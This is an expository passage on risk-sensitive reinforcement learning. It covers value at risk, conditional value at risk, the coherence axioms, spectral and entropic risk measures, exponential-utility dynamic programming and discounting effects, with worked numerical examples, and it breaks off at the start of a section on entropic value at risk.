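# Risk-Sensitive and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Tail Risk

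## Returns, risk measures and conditional value at risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Its usual aim is the highest average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces that average with an objective that gives bad outcomes more weight. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the probability of each total reward it might collect, whereas ordinary methods learn only the mean total. Both apply to problems such as surgery, driving and investment, where a strategy that does well on average can still, very occasionally, end in disaster. Much of the mathematics comes from finance, where banks and their regulators needed a rule for how much capital to hold against losses.

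### The agent and its return

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define one by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state $s_0$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in its current state $s$, moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and receives the reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the probabilities for $s'$ depend only on $s$ and $a$, regardless of what happened earlier.

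A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. One run of $T$ steps under a policy produces a return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$Z^\pi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R_{t+1}.$$

The return $Z^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ is random because two runs of the same policy can pass through different states. The goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the largest mean return, $\mathbb{E}[Z^\pi]$.

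The main tool for finding it is the Bellman equation. Let $V(s)$ be the highest mean return that the agent can get from state $s$ onward. Then, for runs without a fixed end,

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The value of a state is the value of the best action available there, and the value of an action is the average, over the states it may lead to, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the new state. (With a fixed horizon, $V$ also depends on how many steps remain.) Suppose the agent must take one step, with a reward of −1, to reach a junction worth 8.99. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the starting state is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8.99, or about 7.09. The agent can look one step ahead instead of listing every possible run, because $V(s')$ already summarises the rest.

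Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts two ways of solving the equation. Dynamic programming needs to know $P$ and $R$ and updates every state in each sweep. Reinforcement learning works from sampled transitions and updates only the state and action that the agent has just visited. The best-known sampled method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of each action's worth and after every transition moves it a little towards what the agent observed:

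$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward received and $\eta$ a small step size. With a table of finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the right values if the agent keeps visiting every pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, as Delage (2025) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*.

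All of this relies on two properties of averages. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and weighting each branch's mean by its probability and adding the results gives the overall mean. Most risk measures don't have both properties, which causes many of the field's technical difficulties.

### A shortcut with a rare disaster

A policy can have the highest mean return and still carry a small chance of a very large loss. In a small MDP, for example, the agent chooses once between two routes. The safe route always gives a return of 8. The shortcut gives 10 with probability 0.999 and −1000 with probability 0.001. Its mean return is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1000 = 8.99, so an agent that maximises mean return takes the shortcut.

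Whether that is a mistake depends on what the −1000 stands for. If it is money, and a large firm makes the trip thousands of times, the firm probably comes out ahead. If it is an injury, or a loss that ends the firm, the case for using the average is much weaker. Godbout and Durand note that the expectation weights outcomes only by their likelihood, so the optimal policy can still lead to catastrophe on some runs.

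One reply is that the designer got the rewards wrong. If the disaster had scored worse than −1990, the mean return of the shortcut would have fallen below 8 and an ordinary agent would have stayed on the safe route. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, are wary of this remedy, which they call cost function hacking. A designer who keeps adjusting penalties until the behaviour looks cautious can easily produce an agent that behaves irrationally in other situations. They are also wary of planning only for the worst case, since a car that must never crash would have to stay in the garage. Their warning about penalties seems fair, but it doesn't fully answer the reply, because someone also has to choose the level of caution in a risk measure.

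### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

A risk measure is a function that turns the distribution of returns into one number. An agent can then maximise that number in place of the mean. Value at risk (VaR) is the measure that banks made familiar, and Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, could still call it the industry standard. It takes a risk level $\alpha$, the fraction of worst outcomes of interest, and returns the boundary of that fraction:

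$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the shortcut's probability of a return of −1000 or worse is 0.001, which is below $\alpha$. The next possible return is 10, where the cumulative probability reaches 1, so the shortcut's 5% VaR is 10, against 8 for the safe route. An agent that maximises VaR therefore prefers the shortcut by a wider margin than an agent that maximises the mean, and it would do so even if the disaster's return were minus one billion. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example. Converted to rewards, one controller returns −1, −2 or −3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other returns −1, −1.99 or minus ten billion with the same probabilities. At a risk level of 30%, an agent that maximises VaR would choose the second controller because its VaR is 0.01 higher.

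Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes. Its general definition averages all the quantiles up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

The worst 5% of the shortcut's outcomes consists of the whole disaster, with probability 0.001, and a slice of ordinary trips with probability 0.049. So

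$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{0.001 \times (-1000) + 0.049 \times 10}{0.05} = \frac{-0.51}{0.05} = -10.2.$$

The safe route always returns 8, so its CVaR is 8, as is every other summary of its return. Of the three agents, only the one that maximises CVaR rejects the shortcut.

The risk level $\alpha$ controls how cautious the agent is. CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst possible return as $\alpha$ falls to 0. For the shortcut, CVaR is $10 - 1.01/\alpha$ at any level from 0.001 upward, which drops below 8 once $\alpha$ is less than 0.505. An agent that averages only the worse half of its outcomes therefore already avoids the shortcut. Under VaR, the designer would have to set $\alpha$ at 0.001 or lower, which requires knowing the probability of the disaster in advance.

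CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk and tail value at risk, but the formulas given under these names can produce different answers. A common one is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)]$, which agrees with the integral when the distribution is continuous. It gives the wrong value for the shortcut. Every return there is at or below 10, so the formula gives the plain mean, 8.99, and a risk-averse agent using it takes the shortcut. Replacing "at or below" with "below" gives −1000, which is also wrong. Both versions fail because the 5% boundary falls inside the probability mass at 10, and a correct calculation has to count only part of that mass.

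Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared the competing definitions and chose one that keeps its good properties for any distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treated distributions with jumps, which they considered especially important because practical models often use scenarios and finite samples. Delage still uses the looser definition of CVaR as a conditional mean, as do McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm of McCarthy and colleagues averages quantiles, however, so the looser definition causes no error there.

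### CVaR as an optimisation problem

The integral is awkward to optimise, because the boundary of the worst 5% moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way round this that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. In terms of rewards, their formula reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{z}\Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z - Z)^+\big]\Big\},$$

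where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. One can think of $z$ as a target. A higher target earns credit one for one, and every unit by which the return falls short of it costs $1/\alpha$, or 20 at the 5% level.

For the shortcut, a target of 0 gives 0 − 20 × 0.001 × 1000 = −20. A target of 8 gives 8 − 20 × 0.001 × 1008 = −12.16, and a target of 10 gives 10 − 20 × 0.001 × 1010 = −10.2. Above 10, the ordinary trips also fall short of the target, so a target of 12 gives −48.2. The maximum is −10.2, as before, and it occurs at $z = 10$, which is the VaR.

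Increasing $z$ raises the objective at rate 1 and lowers it at rate $\mathbb{P}(Z < z)/\alpha$. The net effect is positive while the probability of falling short of $z$ is below $\alpha$, so the best target is where that probability reaches $\alpha$, which is by definition the $\alpha$-quantile.

The formula is useful because its expectation can be estimated by a sample average. With $N$ sampled returns $Z_1,\dots,Z_N$, one maximises $z - \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i u_i$ subject to $u_i \ge z - Z_i$ and $u_i \ge 0$. If each $Z_i$ is a linear function of the decision, as the return on a portfolio is of the amounts invested, the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve at very large scale. The return of a policy in an MDP is seldom linear in any convenient set of variables, so training algorithms need more than linear programming to optimise the same expression.

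### The coherence axioms

CVaR gives the intuitively right answer on one example, but this doesn't show that it behaves sensibly in general. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". We write $\rho(Z)$ for the value that a measure assigns to a return $Z$, where higher values are better.

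1. Monotonicity: if $Z \ge Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \ge \rho(Z')$. An agent that violates this can prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse.
2. Cash invariance: $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$ for any sure amount $c$. This excludes agents that grow bolder or more timid as their guaranteed income rises. It also fixes the units. A CVaR of −10.2 means that a sure bonus of 10.2 would bring the shortcut exactly up to zero, and a regulator would read that sum as the capital to hold against it.
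3. Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda\rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. Doubling every reward doubles the value, so preferences never reverse merely because the stakes have grown.
4. Superadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \ge \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two gambles held together are worth at least as much as the two valued apart, so the measure never penalises diversification. (Finance texts count capital or losses, reverse the inequality and call it subadditivity.)

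VaR satisfies the first three axioms but fails the fourth. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. Each loan defaults with probability below 5%, so its 5% VaR is 0. A lender who holds both suffers at least one default with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the VaR of the pair is −100. Under VaR, the lender therefore needs no capital if the loans are assessed separately, but 100 if they are assessed together. This gives a bank that manages its risk by VaR a reason to split a portfolio and assess each piece alone, even though doing so doesn't change its possible losses.

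CVaR correctly gives the pair a lower risk than the two loans valued separately. Each loan has a 5% CVaR of 0.04 × (−100) / 0.05 = −80, for a total of −160. For the pair, the worst 5% contains the double default (probability 0.0016, return −200) and single defaults with probability 0.0484, which gives a CVaR of −103.2. The loose conditional mean also fails on this example, because it gives −4 for each loan but about −102 for the pair.

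How much VaR's failure to respect diversification matters depends on the shape of the distribution. Föllmer and Weber note that VaR does respect diversification for jointly Gaussian returns at risk levels up to 50%, because it is then the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. It can fail when returns are lumpy or skewed, as they are when rare disasters are possible. Föllmer and Weber also report that, among measures that depend only on the distribution and respect diversification in the convex sense, CVaR is the least pessimistic one that never exceeds VaR.

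### Weighted averages of quantiles

CVaR gives equal weight to every quantile in the worst $\alpha$ fraction and none to the rest. For example, a third option that pays 8 with probability 0.06 and 100 otherwise has a 5% CVaR of 8, the same as the safe route. An agent that maximises 5% CVaR is therefore indifferent between them.

Spectral risk measures allow a smoother weighting:

$$\rho_\varphi(Z) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du,$$

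where the weights $\varphi(u)$ are non-negative and integrate to 1. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, called $\varphi$ the risk aversion function and worked out which choices of it give a coherent measure. The essential condition is that a worse quantile must never get less weight than a better one. A constant $\varphi = 1$ gives the mean. Setting $\varphi = 1/\alpha$ on the worst $\alpha$ fraction and 0 elsewhere gives CVaR. VaR would put all its weight on the single quantile at $\alpha$ and none on anything worse, which breaks the condition and explains its trouble with the loans.

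Distortion risk measures form much the same class but are defined by altering probabilities. One applies an increasing function $g$, with $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$, to the cumulative probabilities, counted from the worst outcome up, and then takes the mean under the new probabilities. For CVaR, $g(u) = \min(u/\alpha, 1)$. On the shortcut, at the 5% level, this raises the probability of disaster from 0.001 to 0.02 and leaves 0.98 for the ordinary trip, so the mean is again 0.02 × (−1000) + 0.98 × 10 = −10.2. A CVaR-maximiser at this level in effect behaves as if disaster were twenty times as likely as it is. One can also read CVaR as a worst case over such reweighted probabilities. If $g$ is concave, its slope is a decreasing weight function and the measure is coherent. Majumdar and Pavone reserve the name "distortion risk metric" for the coherent cases, though usage varies a little.

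Each of those cases is a mixture of CVaRs at different risk levels, so CVaR is the building block for the entire class. Even the simplest mixture, part mean and part 5% CVaR, removes the indifference described above. With weight $w$ on CVaR, the shortcut is worth $8.99 - 19.19w$, so a small weight of about 0.052 is enough to bring its value below 8.

There is no established way to choose $\varphi$. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) derived weights from two standard utility functions, exponential and power. The exponential function gave risk measures with intuitive properties, but the power function could give measures with perverse ones.

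### Should an agent's risk measure be coherent?

Artzner and colleagues wrote about financial positions. Majumdar and Pavone extended the argument to robots by imagining a Robot Certification Agency that requires each owner, before operating a robot, to pay a deposit large enough to cover the costs the robot might cause. They asked what properties a sensible deposit rule would have, and arrived at the four axioms and two more. Law invariance requires the same deposit for robots with the same distribution of costs. Comonotone additivity requires that if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both is the sum of the separate deposits, because neither cost hedges the other.

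The following table applies the six axioms to some common measures. It includes entropic risk, the value that an agent with exponential utility puts on a gamble, for comparison.

| Measure | Monotone | Cash-invariant | Homogeneous | Superadditive | Comonotone additive | Law-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
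| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The table follows Majumdar and Pavone's except in one cell. They list the mean-variance measure as only law-invariant, but it is also cash-invariant, because a sure bonus raises the mean by the same amount and leaves the variance unchanged. Its main defect is that it is not monotone. In their example, a robot that penalises variance rejects a controller that does at least as well as the alternative under each of four equally likely disturbances, which is hard to justify for any purpose.

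The diversification axioms also apply to an agent that acts many times. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut a thousand times and the designer applies 5% CVaR to the total. If the disasters are independent, the total is worth about 6,500, or 6.5 per trip, compared with −10.2 for a single trip. By six thousand trips, the value per trip has risen just above 8, and the shortcut becomes the better choice. If a single hidden fault makes either all thousand trips fail or none of them, the total is worth −10,200, which is still −10.2 per trip. Comonotone additivity implies this second result, and superadditivity guarantees only that independent trips are worth no less. How much more they are worth depends on the measure. CVaR gives the two cases very different values, while the mean and the worst case, which also satisfy both axioms, give them the same value.

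Coherence is therefore a weak requirement. All six axioms are satisfied by the mean, which leads an agent to take the shortcut, and also by the worst case, which keeps the car in the garage. The axioms guard against certain kinds of inconsistency but don't determine how cautious an agent should be. They also take the rewards as given. Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are in money, whereas the rewards in most reinforcement learning problems are scores that a designer made up. If the designer had scored the disaster at −80 instead of −1000, the 5% CVaR of the shortcut would be 8.2, and the cautious agent would take it.

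Majumdar and Pavone also question diversification. Their example is a humanoid robot with one penalty for leaning its torso away from vertical and another for letting its gaze drift off a target. The robot cannot do one of these tasks without the other, so it is unclear what valuing them separately would mean. They leave open whether to drop superadditivity and comonotone additivity for such low-level control, but defend the other four axioms for robotics in general.

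A different objection, from decision theory, is that CVaR can rate a coin flip between two equally good gambles below either gamble, though it seems reasonable that the flip should be just as good. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a sure 0 has a CVaR of 0, and so does a gamble that loses 10 with probability ¼ and wins 10 otherwise. A fair coin flip between the two loses 10 with probability ⅛, yields 0 with probability ½ and wins 10 with probability ⅜, so its CVaR is −2.5. The agent would therefore accept a small sure loss to avoid the flip, even though it values both of the gambles it could end up with at 0.

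Föllmer and Weber report that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution, only the expectiles pass this test. An expectile is the number that minimises an average squared error in which shortfalls count more heavily than surpluses. With shortfalls weighted nineteen to one, the shortcut's expectile is about −8.9, so an agent that maximises it would also refuse. Delage observes that expectiles are also the only coherent measures that are elicitable, meaning that one can estimate them by minimising an average error over samples, much as Q-learning estimates a mean. CVaR is coherent but not elicitable.

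Coherence also conflicts with robustness in the classical sense, which requires that a small change in the distribution produce only a small change in the estimate. VaR meets this requirement and CVaR does not. If the true probability of disaster were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the shortcut's 5% CVaR would fall from −10.2 to −30.4, while its VaR would stay at 10. Föllmer and Weber describe this as a real trade-off, though they add that measures like CVaR are meant to be sensitive to the tail. That defence seems right for an agent facing rare disasters, because VaR would stay at 10 for any disaster probability up to 5%.

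Positive homogeneity is the axiom with the least support. Consider a bet that wins 30 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 with probability 0.01. Its 5% CVaR is 4, so the agent accepts. If the stakes are multiplied by a thousand, the CVaR is 4,000, so the agent prefers the larger bet, even if it could not survive a loss of 100,000. Föllmer and Weber call this feature of coherent measures questionable from a financial point of view. Majumdar and Pavone defend homogeneity on the ground that rescaling all costs only changes the units. But a change of units would also rescale any parameter of the measure that is in units of reward, such as the size of loss that the agent can absorb. Their argument therefore does not cover the case where the stakes grow and the agent's resources stay the same.

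Föllmer and Weber therefore prefer a wider class, the convex risk measures. These keep monotonicity and cash invariance and replace the last two axioms with one condition, which in terms of rewards is

$$\rho(\lambda Z + (1-\lambda)Z') \ge \lambda\rho(Z) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Z') \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Under a convex risk measure, such as entropic risk, splitting a fixed stake between two gambles is never riskier than the weighted average of their separate risks, but the agent may become more cautious as the stake grows.

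## Exponential utility and entropic risk

Entropic risk comes from expected utility theory, which is older than the coherence axioms. In this theory, an agent attaches a utility $u(z)$ to every return $z$ and maximises its average utility. If $u$ is concave, a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds, so the agent is risk-averse. The exponential utility function is

$$u(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(1 - e^{-\beta z}\big),$$

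where a positive $\beta$ sets the strength of the aversion. A negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-seeking, as *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) notes.

Economists measure risk aversion by $-u''(z)/u'(z)$, the curvature of the utility function relative to its slope. For exponential utility, this ratio is $\beta$ at every $z$. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that no other risk-sensitive utility function keeps this ratio constant. An agent that has already earned 500 therefore judges the next gamble as it would if it had earned nothing.

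### From utility to entropic risk

An average utility has no natural units, so it helps to ask which sure return $c$ the agent would value as much as the gamble $Z$. Setting $u(c) = \mathbb{E}[u(Z)]$ gives $e^{-\beta c} = \mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta Z}]$, and taking logarithms gives the entropic risk measure:

$$\rho_\beta(Z) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is close to 0, $e^{-\beta Z}$ is close to $1 - \beta Z$ and the formula reduces to the mean. When $\beta$ is very large, the worst return has by far the largest exponential and dominates the expectation. If that return is $z_{\min}$ and has probability $p$, the value is roughly $z_{\min} + \log(1/p)/\beta$, which tends to $z_{\min}$. Between these limits, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, show by a Taylor expansion,

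$$\rho_\beta(Z) \approx \mathbb{E}[Z] - \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(Z) \quad \text{for small } \beta.$$

For the shortcut, which returns 10 with probability 0.999 and −1000 otherwise, the variance is about 1,019. At $\beta = 0.001$ the exact value is 8.26 and the approximation gives 8.48. Both are above 8, so the agent still takes the shortcut. At $\beta = 0.01$ the exact value is −313 and the approximation gives 3.9. The agent rejects the shortcut in either case, but the approximation greatly understates the risk penalty. The exact value falls to 8 at $\beta \approx 0.00123$.

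The approximation fails because it drops terms that are no longer small. At $\beta = 0.01$ the variance term subtracts 5.1, while the next two terms, which depend on the skewness and the heaviness of the tails, subtract 17.1 and 43.1. "Small $\beta$" means that $\beta$ times the range of returns is small, and here that product is about 10. The disaster happens once in a thousand trips, but it contributes 22.03 of the total expectation of 22.93 in the exact formula.

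For large $\beta$, the value depends strongly on the size of the disaster and only weakly on its probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, the shortcut has a value of −931, and making the disaster ten times rarer raises it only to −908. The same change would raise the 5% CVaR from −10.2 to 7.98.

### Dynamic programming with products

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximised this sure equivalent in MDPs. They used value iteration for processes of finite duration and policy iteration for infinite ones. The policy iteration method finds the best stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step.

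The method works because the exponential of a sum is a product. Without discounting, let $W_t(s)$ be the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta \times \text{future return}}]$ that the agent can achieve from state $s$ at step $t$. Then $W_T(s) = 1$ at the end of the run, and

$$W_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta R(s,a,s')}\, W_{t+1}(s').$$

This is the multiplicative Bellman equation. The rewards collected before step $t$ enter only as a positive factor common to all the available actions, so they can't change which action is best. Under CVaR they can, because a lucky start may leave the agent with nothing to fear from the worst 5%. Writing $V_t = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log W_t$ puts the equation back into units of reward:

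$$V_t(s) = \max_a\Big\{-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta [R(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')]}\Big\}.$$

The equation differs from the ordinary one only in using an entropic average over next states instead of a plain one. If reaching the shortcut gives a reward of −1, the value of the starting state at $\beta = 0.001$ is 8.26 − 1 = 7.26.

In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) use the name "tower property" for the fact that the entropic risk of a return equals the entropic risk of its conditional entropic risks. Earlier work they cite proved that no other convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution is consistent over time in this way, if the mean and the worst case are counted as limits of entropic risk. Entropic risk is therefore more important in reinforcement learning than its behaviour on single gambles would suggest.

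The same structure has a drawback. The entropic risk of a sum of independent returns is exactly the sum of their entropic risks, so repeating a gamble independently never reduces the risk per repetition. At $\beta = 0.01$ each independent trip by the shortcut is worth −313, however many trips the agent makes. An agent that applied 5% CVaR to the total return would accept a series of six thousand. The entropic measure is also very sensitive to dependence between risks. At $\beta = 0.001$ the agent accepts any number of independent trips, but if a hidden fault makes a thousand trips succeed or fail together, their value falls to about −993 each.

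Over an infinite run, the agent can maximise the sure equivalent per step. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* form a non-negative matrix by multiplying each transition probability by the exponential of the corresponding cost. If all states communicate under a fixed policy, the expected exponential of the total cost eventually changes by a factor of $\lambda$ each step, where $\lambda$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The sure equivalent per step is then $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\lambda$.

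### Linear control and its breakdown

Exponential utility also has an exact solution in one important continuous problem, the control of a linear system. The state $x_t$ follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $u_t$ is the control and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. The agent loses reward in proportion to the squares of the state and the control. If it maximises mean return, the best control is a fixed matrix times the state, and that matrix doesn't depend on $\Sigma$.

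*Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) solved the linear-quadratic-Gaussian control problem with exponential utility. The best control is still linear, but it now depends on the noise covariance. Whittle developed the theory further from 1981. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2025) added random exploration to a form of the problem that investment managers use.

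A lecture from Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* derives the solution backwards in time. Suppose that the value of the next state is $-\frac12 x^\top M x$ plus a constant. Before choosing the control, a risk-averse agent replaces $M$ by

$$\tilde M = M + \beta M(\Sigma^{-1} - \beta M)^{-1}M.$$

With a single state variable and noise variance $\sigma^2$, this is $M/(1 - \beta\sigma^2 M)$. If $M$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, the penalty doubles at $\beta = 0.5$, grows tenfold at $\beta = 0.9$ and becomes infinite at $\beta = 1$. The Gaussian density falls as $e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}$ while the exponential of the loss rises as $e^{\beta M w^2/2}$, and the expectation diverges once the exponential rises at least as fast as the density falls. In the general case this happens as soon as $\Sigma^{-1} - \beta M$ stops being positive definite at any step. Above the critical $\beta$ every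 policy has a value of minus infinity, so the objective no longer distinguishes good controllers from bad ones, a failure control theorists call "neurotic breakdown".

In the lecture's numerical example, the trade-off worsens before that point. The risk-neutral controller has a mean return of −0.320 and a standard deviation of 0.387. Raising $\beta$ to 1.25 makes the mean about 5% worse and reduces the standard deviation by 8%. At $\beta = 2$, the mean is 20% worse than the risk-neutral controller's, but the standard deviation is only 10% lower.

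### What discounting does to β

Multiplying a return by a constant $c > 0$ has the same effect as changing the level of risk aversion:

$$\rho_\beta(cZ) = c\,\rho_{c\beta}(Z).$$

Discounting multiplies the future by $\gamma$ at every step, so the agent's effective risk parameter at step $t$ is $\beta\gamma^t$. The Bellman equation for the total discounted return, which Chung and Sobel published in 1987, links the value at $\beta$ to the value at $\gamma\beta$:

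$$V_\beta(s) = \max_a\Big\{-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\gamma\beta}(s')]}\Big\}.$$

As a result, the best action in a state can depend on the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$, an agent refuses the shortcut at the start. By step 209, its effective $\beta$ has dropped below 0.00123, and it accepts the same gamble. This is a drawback for anyone worried about rare disasters, because the agent treats distant ones almost as a risk-neutral agent would.

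Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate the effect with an example from Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976). Every second step, an agent with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ chooses between a bold gamble, worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and a cautious one, worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. At the first choice, the cautious gamble has the higher entropic value, 1.10 against 0.68. At the second, the effective $\beta$ is 0.25, and the bold gamble has the higher value, 1.52 against 1.26. The best policy is to choose the cautious gamble the first time and the bold gamble every time after that.

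Jaquette proved that in any finite MDP the best policy eventually stops changing over time. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of structure to develop planning methods with explicit stopping conditions. These methods produce near-optimal policies that vary only over the first $N$ steps, where $N$ grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so a time-dependent policy need not be very complicated. The methods require a known transition model.

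Porteus had proposed an alternative in 1975, which keeps $\beta$ fixed at every stage:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')}.$$

This recursive version has a stationary optimal policy, but its objective differs from the original. In Jaquette's example, its optimal policy takes the cautious gamble every time. That policy is worth about 1.53 under the original objective, compared with 1.64 for the best policy. The two objectives coincide without discounting.

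### Learning from samples

Q-learning can't estimate the recursive equation directly, because the expectation is inside a logarithm and the logarithm of one sample is a biased estimate. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, offered two remedies, both for the recursive objective. One algorithm keeps a second table that tracks the expectation with larger step sizes and feeds its logarithm into the slower update of $Q$. The other learns $x(s,a) = e^{-(\beta/\gamma)Q(s,a)}$ instead. After each transition it applies

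$$x(s,a) \leftarrow x(s,a) + \eta\Big[e^{-(\beta/\gamma) r}\big(\min_{a'}x(s',a')\big)^\gamma - x(s,a)\Big],$$

which needs no logarithm and no second table.

In a small example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state where the reward is −10 at every later step. The ordinary Q-value is 0.92 for the risky action and 0.83 for the safe one. The recursive entropic values are −47.6 and 0, respectively.

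Thoppe and colleagues stated that the learned policy is also the best stationary policy for the original discounted objective. An overlapping team, Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), corrects this in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, reporting that the two objectives can rank stationary policies differently. For problems with non-negative rewards in which every stationary policy eventually reaches an end state, the gap in expected exponentials is at most $K(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ bounds the expected length of a run. Those expectations lie between 0 and 1, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only if $K$ is below 100.

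Naskar and colleagues also proved that the errors of both algorithms shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ updates. They tested the algorithms on a slippery grid where falling off a cliff incurs a loss of 30. Ordinary Q-learning learned a path along the edge, as did the single-table algorithm at $\beta = 0.0001$, while both algorithms learned paths away from the edge at $\beta = 10$. Setting $\beta = 10$ is close to worst-case planning, since a loss of 30 enters the update with a factor of about $e^{333}$. The test therefore shows that the algorithms respond to $\beta$, but provides little evidence about how they behave at moderate levels of caution.

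Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that improves the objective, can also use entropic risk. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) derives such a method for robots and notes that its objective also counts the randomness of the agent's own exploration as risk. In a simple test problem, risk-averse updates always reduced exploration, which can make the agent settle too early on a poor policy.

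### The choice of β and entropic value at risk

A common complaint is that $\beta$ is hard to interpret. It has units of one over reward, so the same value implies a different degree of risk aversion when the reward scale changes. If the designer records both routes' rewards in units a tenth of the size, the safe route returns 80 and the shortcut 100 or −10,000. An agent with $\beta = 0.001$ now rejects the shortcut that it accepted before. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that designers usually normalise rewards in MDPs. Normalising makes the units consistent, but the designer still has to choose $\beta$.

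A better approach is to solve the problem for every $\beta$. In a finite problem, the optimal policy stays the same over intervals of $\beta$, so finitely many policies cover all values. The designer can then compare these policies by a more familiar measure, such as CVaR or the probability of falling below a threshold.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that dependence on scale is also why entropic risk is not coherent. This objection is weaker because the case for positive homogeneity is weak. At $\beta = 0.001$, the earlier bet, which wins 30 or loses 100, is worth 28.6. With stakes a thousand times larger, it is worth about −95,400, so the agent accepts the small bet and refuses the large one.

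For those who want coherence, entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes $\beta$ by optimising over it:

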